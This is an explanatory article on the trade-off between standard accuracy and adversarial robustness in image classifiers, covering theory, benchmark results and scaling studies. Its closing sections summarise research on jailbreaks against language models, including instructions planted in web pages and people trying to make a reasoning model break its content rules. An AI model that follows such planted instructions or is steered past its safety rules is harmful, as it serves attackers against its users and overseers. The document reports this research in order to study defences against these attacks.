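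Suppose the value to predict is the sum of the first and third of three features, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which has the value 1. Many sets of weights fit this input, and a learner that selects the smallest weights gets (0, 0, 1). If the training data also includes an altered input, (1, 1, 0), whose true value is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both inputs are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

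Whether this is an improvement depends on the new inputs. If the features average zero and vary independently, with a variance of 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the original weights have a mean squared error of 1. The new weights halve the mistake on the first feature but also use the irrelevant second one, which raises the error to 2.75.

This task has a rule that is perfect with or without an attack, unlike the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. The harm arises because, when data are limited, many sets of weights fit and the learner favors small ones. With enough varied examples, only the true weights would fit. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues similarly found that the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew.

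### Unlabelled data as a remedy

Labelled images are expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that much of the extra data can be unlabelled. Their method, robust self-training, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model for robustness on both sets.

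On the task from Schmidt and colleagues, this method needs only as many labels as ordinary learning does. It still needs about as many inputs as robust learning would otherwise require, but most of them can be unlabelled. This works because the first model labels most inputs correctly, and averaging enough inputs labelled this way still recovers the means.

Robust self-training also fixes the three-feature example. The second feature varies most in the unlabelled inputs, so its weight affects predictions most. The method chooses weights that fit both training inputs and otherwise keep predictions as close as possible to those of the ordinary model. These weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), with an error of only 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the method never has a higher standard error than the ordinary model, and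 its robust error equals its standard error.

They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, using a 20-step attack at the 8/255 budget.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
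| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improved both accuracies for both robust methods, so a shortage of data caused part of the original conflict. But with the same images, the best robust model was still 4.6 points less accurate than the ordinary one. Either 500,000 images are too few, or the guarantee for linear regression does not fully carry over to neural networks.

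Labels for the extra data matter much less than its relevance to the task. Carmon and colleagues lost at most one percentage point of robust accuracy when they removed the labels from 531,000 extra house-number images in SVHN. In their theoretical model, if only a tenth of the unlabelled inputs belong to the task, the learner needs ten times as many relevant inputs than if all of them did, and so a hundred times as many inputs in total.

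Some labelled images are also of little use. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked training images by how often a network classified them correctly under attack during training. The lowest-ranked images tend to look ambiguous. Removing the bottom 40% of CIFAR-10 reduced robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the top half alone, adversarial training gave only slightly lower standard accuracy than ordinary training. The gap may be small partly because ordinary training does worse without the ambiguous images.

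### Models that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed a task in which every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with 51% probability. With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum is right 99.997% of the time. But the sum averages only 800 in the correct direction, and an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can shift it by 20,000, enough to reverse its sign. Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before summing undoes the attack completely and keeps the accuracy at 99.997%.

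No linear classifier can be both accurate and robust on this task, although a slightly more complex model can. Using fewer features gives the attacker less to exploit but lowers accuracy, and the trade-off is steep. A classifier that uses one feature is right 51% of the time with or without an attack. One that sums three features is right 51.5% of the time without an attack but only 13% with one.

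Schmidt and colleagues found a similar effect in MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. Replacing a network's first layer with a fixed threshold greatly reduced the number of training examples it needed to become robust. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values and a threshold cannot undo an attack.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

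For richer data, a robust model may need many more parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the number. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the ℓ2 size of the input change that causes it. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples with d features so closely that it has partly fitted the random noise in their labels. Its Lipschitz constant must then be at least of order

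$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant near 1, takes about nd.

The proof is a counting argument that assumes the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes smooth functions almost constant. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, the chance that its output is far from its average on a random input is about e^(−d/L²). Because the labels are noisy, a given function can match all n of them only by luck, with probability about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, if the parameters are not enormous. One of these is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

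MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. Because the images have far fewer underlying dimensions than pixels, Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with an effective dimension, which they put between 15 and 150. The table shows √(nd/p) for both ends of that range and for the full pixel count.

| Parameters p | d = 15 | d = 150 | d = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 3.9 | 12 | 28 |
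| 200,000 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 15 |
| 3 million | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 47 million | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If inputs are scaled so that two typical images are about 1 apart, a constant of 28 means that the output can change from one label to another over about 1/28 of that distance. The formula gives only orders of magnitude, and values below 1 mean that it no longer implies a need for a larger model.

Using the effective dimensions, a smooth fit to MNIST needs between 0.9 million and 9 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke considered the estimated range a better match for these results than the classical rule of one parameter per example, but called the comparison highly speculative. They estimated that good robust models for ImageNet would need 10 billion to 100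 billion parameters. The networks being trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

The theorem supports only cautious conclusions. It concerns ℓ2 changes and how closely a model fits its training data, while the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on test images. A developer can also avoid the bound by stopping training before the model fits the noise. Under the theorem's assumptions, a smooth fit requires nd parameters, but having that many does not guarantee one.

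Later work has tested how far the law depends on its assumptions. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) extended it from smooth outputs to classifiers, measuring robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They again found that a robust fit needs about nd parameters, and in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 this distance grew with network width. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. The limit cannot be dropped in general, because Bubeck and Sellke built three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.

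The assumption about the inputs matters more. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) studied distributions in which smooth functions deviate from their average more often. For models with many more parameters than examples, the bound weakens to roughly n√d/p, and for some distributions this weakening is unavoidable. Under the weaker bound, a smooth fit to MNIST-sized data would require about 1.7 million parameters instead of 47 million, even with all 784 pixels counted.

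### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

A model large enough to represent a robust solution can still fail to learn it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on artificial data with simple and complex features, where a classifier must use both kinds to resist large perturbations. Networks adversarially trained against perturbations of that size had 50% accuracy even without an attack, which is no better than guessing.

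A better training method might fix that, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that on some tasks it could help only a little. They first showed that a lack of data need not be the obstacle. If a list of N candidate classifiers contains a robust one, a learner can find one nearly as good by choosing the candidate that makes the fewest errors under attack, and the number of examples it needs is proportional to log N. For 2^100 candidates, a modest multiple of 100 examples is enough, but checking every candidate would take about 10^30 evaluations.

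They then built a task on which a large class of algorithms cannot efficiently learn a robust classifier. A simple linear rule separates the two classes, but it is fragile. The robust signal is hidden in a few directions of a high-dimensional space, where the classes are far apart but share many summary statistics, such as their means and variances. The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, which include standard gradient-based training. The number of averages such an algorithm needs grows exponentially with the dimension d, even if each average is extremely precise.

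In Nakkiran's second construction, even running the robust classifier takes exponential time. People recognise objects quickly, which suggests that object recognition does not require exponential time. But this does not show that a robust classifier is easy to learn from a labelled dataset.

### What full flexibility guarantees

Morris and colleagues considered the opposite extreme, in which the learner can choose any classifier and has unlimited computation. The best robust boundary then lies within order √ε of the Bayes boundary, or within order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. This result limits the distance between the boundaries but not the accuracy lost. If ε is 0.1 and the unknown constant in the bound is 1, the √ε bound still allows a distance of about 0.32, roughly three times as far as the attacker can move an input.

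Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite data, but it requires enough examples to cover the input space densely. With d features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the √ε bound requires ε^(−3d/2) examples, and the tighter bound requires slightly more than ε^(−2d). Their general upper limit is ε^(−3d). For ε = 0.1 and only 10 features, these numbers are 10^15, about 10^20 and 10^30.

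Each additional feature multiplies the first of these numbers by about 32. The proof requires these numbers of examples, but fewer might be enough in practice. Morris and colleagues suggest that the true requirement for a smooth boundary may be closer to ε^(−d), which is still 10^10 examples for 10 features. If MNIST's estimated 14 underlying dimensions replaced d, the √ε bound at the same ε would require 10^21 images, far more than the 60,000 in the training set.

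## How much accuracy do robust image classifiers lose?

The theorems do not establish how much accuracy robust classifiers lose on photographs. Measuring this requires a reliable estimate of robust accuracy and an ordinary model for comparison. For years, many papers overestimated robust accuracy and left out the ordinary model.

### Weak attacks and inflated scores

Many early defences seemed to work because they disabled the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A gradient attack relies on how the loss changes when a pixel changes very slightly. With rounding, that change is zero almost everywhere, so the attack has no direction to follow. But moving a pixel from 0.549 to 0.551 now changes its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so small changes can still fool the network.

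AutoAttack, RobustBench's test, guards against this because its four attacks work in different ways. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) cites this variety as a reason to trust AutoAttack scores.

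The choice of attack still makes a large difference. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one fast training method gave 51.3% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.4% under AutoAttack. Training on the plain one-step attack at a budget of 8/255 gave 84.9% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, although the same method worked at 4/255.

RobustBench also excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because such defences often just make gradient attacks harder. For each model it records the best known robust accuracy as well as the AutoAttack score, since an attack designed for one particular model may do more damage. For example, MeanSparse adds a filtering step to an already robust network. On CIFAR-100 it has 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.66% for the original network. According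 to RobustBench, an attack that worked around the added step lowered MeanSparse's accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's.

### 186 robust models and their ordinary counterparts

For each of 186 models from RobustBench, Bunzel looked up the standard accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture, or with a related one if nobody had published that figure. The losses below are average differences in standard accuracy, in percentage points.

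| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss, same or related architecture | Loss, same architecture only | Loss against best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) | 29.5 |
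| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) | 17.9 |

The last column overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models have different architectures and some learned from huge collections of extra images. The matched columns come closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training.

These averages include old models, and newer ones are more accurate. The mean standard accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack is a MeanSparse network with 93.6% standard and 75.3% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is 5.9 points lower than that of the best ordinary model.

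A few robust models are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by at most 0.4 points. One of them has 95.5% standard and 87.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget, but every such case there compares the robust model with an ordinary model of a related architecture. The only case in which the architectures match exactly is on ImageNet, where the robust model leads by 0.39 points.

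The matching is the weakest part of the method. Of the 184 matches, 94 are to a related architecture, and the CIFAR-100 figures seem to contain an error. Bunzel reports a loss of 20.2 points for the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.1% standard accuracy. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the score he gives for the related network on CIFAR-10. Another ordinary network from the same family scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss only 5.6 points. The average loss of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high. The direct-match figure of 14.0 points is safer, though it covers only ten models.

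Other choices may make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. The scores for ordinary models come from original papers and public code collections, which used different training recipes. For ImageNet, Bunzel used networks trained with the original recipes even where better recipes exist. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models for the ℓ∞ budget were trained on extra data, while their ordinary counterparts generally were not.

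### The same network trained both ways

Hou and Liu (2026) made a cleaner comparison by changing only the training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, they trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, at five perturbation budgets and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training budget | CIFAR-10 standard accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-100 standard accuracy |
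|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% | 69.8% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 28.7% | 66.1% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% | 61.1% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% | 55.6% |

The loss depends heavily on the size of the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10, training with perturbations of up to 1/255 lowered accuracy on clean images by two points and raised accuracy under attacks of that size from 57.9% to 86.8%. Training with perturbations of up to 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

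Starting from a strong pretrained model does not avoid the loss. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) adversarially trained a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Its standard accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.1% to 64.1% on CIFAR-100. Its robust accuracy rose from zero to 41.2% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on CIFAR-100. Updating only the 5% or so of parameters that matter most for robustness gave about the same robust accuracy, but in most cases standard accuracy fell further.

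These losses are larger than Bunzel's averages for the same budget, and much larger than those of the leading CIFAR-10 models. The leading models are bigger, and most were trained on far more images.

### Generated images and mixed classifiers

Robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning, and a generative model can supply them by producing new images in the style of CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a large network trained on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real one, that reached 93.7% standard and 73.7% robust accuracy. Another of their models, trained without any real CIFAR-10 images, reached 93.3% and 71.7%. A network that Hou and Liu trained at the same budget on the standard dataset had 86.4% standard accuracy, although it was also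 smaller than the best of these models.

No later model seems to have taken the lead on CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network from Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench. The MeanSparse network has a higher AutoAttack score, but it has probably lost first place for the same reason as on CIFAR-100. Much of the recent work makes small improvements to small networks. For example, *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) raised a ResNet-18's standard accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and its robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%, partly by using weaker attacks on training images near the decision boundary.

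Another approach is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a method published in 2024, takes a weighted average of their probabilities without retraining either. Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary network 0.4, and an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the ordinary network gives "dog" 100%. If the robust network still gives "cat" 90%, the total is 0.54 for "cat" and 0.46 for "dog", so the combined answer is correct. On the unaltered picture, the robust network might give "dog" 55% and "cat" 45%. If the ordinary network gives "cat" 100%, the total for "cat" is 0.67, and the combined answer is again correct.

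The attack succeeds if the robust network is right but unsure. If it gave "cat" only 60%, the total for "dog" would be 0.64. The method works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's scores before averaging to widen that difference in confidence.

According to Bunzel, MixedNUTS loses the least standard accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model at the ℓ∞ budget. It falls 4.3 points below the best ordinary model, which puts its standard accuracy at about 95.2%. A copy of the early-2024 leaderboard on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website lists its robust accuracy as 69.7%. The two models ranked above it had about 93.3% standard and 71% robust accuracy. Mixing therefore raised standard accuracy by roughly two points and lowered robust accuracy by about one, but it requires running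 two networks.

Hou and Liu (2026) built a network that lets the user choose the balance between accuracy and robustness after training. The network takes the perturbation budget as an input, and a small added component rescales its internal features to match. During training, the budget varies at random. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the network reached 93.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.2% under attack at 8/255, compared with 84.1% and 43.1% for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255.

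But these two results come from different settings of the network. Someone who doesn't know whether an image has been attacked must choose one setting for both clean and attacked images, so the network does not remove the trade-off. The method also did worse on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where the ResNet-18 version had 55.0% standard accuracy, compared with 60.4% for ordinary training.

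### How far more computation can go

Bigger networks and more data may not be enough to close the remaining gap, because robust accuracy seems to grow very slowly with computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and found that the best robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%.

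Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% a year later, with far less computation than this formula predicts. Taken at face value, it implies that getting there from Debenedetti and colleagues' best result of 60.1% would take several hundred million times as much computation. But the formula describes one range of training recipes, and a better recipe can exceed its predictions. Debenedetti and colleagues had used at most a million generated images, and they noted that models trained with generated data improved faster as computation grew. They also found published results hard to reproduce. When they followed the recipe for a model with a reported robust accuracy of 63.6%, they got 59.9%.

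Bartoldson and colleagues varied network size, the number of generated images and the quality of those images. They then fitted the loss L with a formula of this kind:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. Even with perfect generated images, this remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

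They also put human performance at roughly that level, and estimated that reaching it would take about 10^30 operations. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 around 3,000 years, and is up to a billion times the computation their own best model needed. Better methods could reduce the computation required, as theirs did. They trained a network with 79 million parameters that beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, using the same amount of training computation.

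*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* tests the effects of data and computation separately. It measures certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a mathematical guarantee rules out any successful attack, with a small ℓ2 budget. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five percentage points, even though the networks given fewer images were trained for proportionally longer. Extra computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit diminished as more was added. These results agree with the larger studies that data matters a great deal, but they cannot confirm a ceiling of 90% because the experiments used different networks and a different norm.

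### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Part of the missing 10% may be due to the test itself. Hesse and colleagues chose weaker attacks for their comparison because AutoAttack pushed nearly all ordinary models below 10% accuracy. They also cited criticism that AutoAttack can noticeably alter an image.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They judged 727 images invalid, about 7% of the full 10,000-image test set. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, and the picture often looked like the wrong class.

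If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%. Excluding the invalid images would raise that to 96.5%, and the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Invalid images therefore account for much of the apparent limit on human accuracy, but only about 28% of the model's errors.

Three raters from the research team are a small and possibly biased sample. But they were on average 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions, so their errors came partly from the attack and not only from the low quality of tiny images. The attacks also targeted an unusually robust model. Earlier work had found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily, so attacks on less robust ones might produce fewer invalid images.

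This result complicates the earlier evidence that CIFAR-10 classes are well separated. An attack with a budget of 8/255 cannot turn an image into a real training image of another class, but it can sometimes make people see another class. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that attacks during training also produce invalid images. A network trained to give such an image its original label is learning a wrong answer, so some of the accuracy lost at 8/255 may come from a budget that is too large for certain images.

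Higher robust accuracy would not necessarily make classifiers agree with people in general. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but the design guarantees an average of half because each choice matches exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers. A better test used 17 other robust models that were not involved in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

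## When do robustness and performance rise together?

The accuracy losses described so far come from training a network on a full dataset and testing it on ordinary images from the same source. Under other conditions, training against attacks can improve performance. More capable models also tend to be more robust to natural changes in their inputs, though they can still be vulnerable to attacks.

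### When training data are scarce

Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers on datasets of increasing size, with and without adversarial training against an ℓ2 attacker. With few examples, adversarial training gave higher standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the ordinary classifiers were more accurate.

Adversarial training can improve accuracy when training data is scarce. Like adding mirror images to a small dataset, it trains the network on altered copies that keep their labels, but it chooses the copies the network is most likely to misclassify. A network trained on only a few handwritten sevens may rely on a faint mark they happen to share, and the altered copies discourage this. With thousands of sevens, ordinary training already does so, and adversarial training mainly stops the network from using fragile patterns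 that do predict the label. The benefit with little data was weaker on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, possibly because ignoring small pixel changes matters less for recognising those images.

Altered copies of training inputs do not always help a learner with little data. In the three-feature example from Raghunathan and colleagues, a correctly labelled altered input led the learner to use an irrelevant feature. Such inputs help when they rule out a mistake the learner would otherwise make, but they do harm if the simplest way to fit the expanded data introduces a new mistake.

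### Attacked images as extra training data

Training on attacked images can raise accuracy even on a full dataset if the network processes them separately. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) attributed part of the usual accuracy loss to batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each internal feature using its mean and spread over the current batch. Suppose a feature averages 2 on ordinary images and 6 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the network subtracts the overall mean of 4, so neither kind is centred on zero.

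AdvProp trains on both ordinary and adversarial images, keeping separate normalisation statistics for each but sharing the rest of the network. At test time it uses only the statistics for ordinary images. The table shows standard accuracy on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 during training.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-200 | EfficientNet-B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 79.3% | 84.5% |
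| Adversarial, shared normalisation | 73.5% | 77.9% | 85.1% |
| AdvProp | 77.1% | 80.1% | 85.2% |

The large EfficientNet gained accuracy even with shared normalisation. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at representing both kinds of image together, and that earlier studies saw only losses because they used weaker networks and perturbation budgets of 16/255. But the large ResNet-200 still lost accuracy without separate normalisation, so architecture matters as well as size.

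AdvProp also raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. Xie and colleagues did not test the networks under attack, so their results show that training on attacked images can improve accuracy, but not that networks can gain resistance to attacks without losing accuracy. Like other adversarial training, the method requires a lot of computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that a version restricted to the computing budget of ordinary training reached only 66.8% accuracy.

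### Robust networks as starting points for new tasks

Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to a task with less data. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that adversarially trained networks made better starting points than standard ones on most of 12 image classification tasks. They did so despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet, which usually makes a network a worse starting point.

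When only a new final layer was trained and the rest of the network was kept fixed, robust networks were about five percentage points more accurate on average than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks reached 95.5%, against 81.3% for ordinary networks. When the whole network was retrained, the average advantage fell to less than one point, and ordinary networks were very slightly ahead on two tasks.

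Salman and colleagues adversarially trained six architectures with the same ℓ2 budget of 3, and those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on CIFAR-10. But robustness has a separate benefit that can outweigh lost ImageNet accuracy. One architecture scored 61.0% on ImageNet after ordinary training and only 41.0% after adversarial training, yet the robust version did slightly better on CIFAR-10, 96.0% against 95.6%.

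The best training budget depends on the new task. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but around ten times smaller for most of the others. Salman and colleagues suspect that this reflects how much fine detail a task requires. A network trained to ignore changes of a certain size cannot use details smaller than that. When they shrank all the images to CIFAR-10's resolution and enlarged them again, the differences between tasks largely disappeared, which supports this idea.

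A transferred network may keep only some of its resistance to attacks. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) compared CIFAR classifiers built on a robust ImageNet network with classifiers trained adversarially from scratch. The transferred classifiers were more accurate on ordinary images but less robust. When each class had very few training images, they were both more accurate and more robust.

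### Accuracy before and after a natural shift

In the cases so far, robustness training has improved performance. Improving performance can also improve robustness, because a classifier that is more accurate than another on the original data is usually also more accurate when the data change naturally.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected much as the original test set was. Among the 78 models with no special robustness training, accuracy on the original test set predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding, where 1 means that all the points lie on a line. The r² was 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 for the least predictable of the four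 new datasets.

All the models, including the most accurate, lost accuracy on ImageNetV2. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues measured how far each model lay above the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy after a shift. If models with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% after a shift, one that scores 75% has 7 points of what they call effective robustness.

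Effective robustness can make a model look better than it is. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness because they coped well with small differences between neighbouring frames. But those built on ResNet-50 were still 8.5 points less accurate on the changed frames than their ordinary counterparts, because their lower accuracy on the unchanged frames outweighed their gain in stability.

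Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that gave effective robustness to several natural shifts. The gains were at most about two points among the more accurate models on the new datasets, and one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the trend line.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the study to more than 3,000 models, including simple methods such as nearest neighbours.

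| Training images | Images after the shift | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

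Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on normally distributed data. For such data, a linear classifier's accuracy depends on how many standard deviations lie between each class mean and the decision boundary. A classifier with a distance of 1.28 standard deviations is 90% accurate, and one with a distance of 1.64 is 95% accurate. If a shift doubles the noise in every direction, both distances halve, and the accuracies fall to about 74% and 79%. The better classifier stays ahead, and plotting classifiers' distances after the shift against their distances before it gives a straight line. The fits in the table use accuracies converted into these distances.

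The pattern can fail if the shift adds more noise in some directions than in others, because two equally accurate classifiers may depend on different directions. Miller and colleagues found much weaker correlations when they added random noise to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images. The pattern also failed on tissue slides from a new hospital. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

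Later studies found more exceptions. In *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024), vision-language models and ordinary image classifiers followed separate lines, so accuracy predicted performance after a shift only within each family. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the correlation can become negative when training labels contain errors and the data include many irrelevant features. A model can use those features to memorise the errors, which does little harm until a shift changes the features.

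The ability to recognise that an image belongs to none of the known classes follows accuracy less closely. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that this ability improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, and declined slightly above that. Most models below that level were adversarially trained, so the improvement partly reflects differences in training method.

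### Larger language models

Language models also face deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models resist attacks better. They trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters on tasks such as identifying spam, then measured how often added text changed a correct answer into a wrong one.

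Size alone did not reliably make models more robust. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size gave no clear benefit on a task that involved comparing word lengths.

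Adversarial training worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image experiments. But each model performed only one narrow task, so the result does not show what a general-purpose assistant would lose.

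Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each round used more. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker inserted text at a slightly different position from the one used in training. No model reliably resisted attacks that added text at the start of the prompt.

Attackers also benefit from more computation. In a spam experiment, Howe and colleagues found that when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attack succeeded more often at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues well beyond those sizes.

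### More time to reason

A reasoning model can also spend more computation on each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks. In some tests, an attacker controlled part of an arithmetic prompt and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. In others, the attacker planted instructions in a web page. With enough reasoning, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero.

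Longer reasoning generally improves ordinary performance too, so capability and robustness rose together here. In another test, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, but about 16 at each of the three levels in between.

More reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous, because an attacker could often rephrase a harmful request so that answering it no longer clearly broke a rule. Some attacks became more successful at first as reasoning increased, because the model needed a certain amount of reasoning to do what the attacker wanted. Attackers could also try to make the model reason less.

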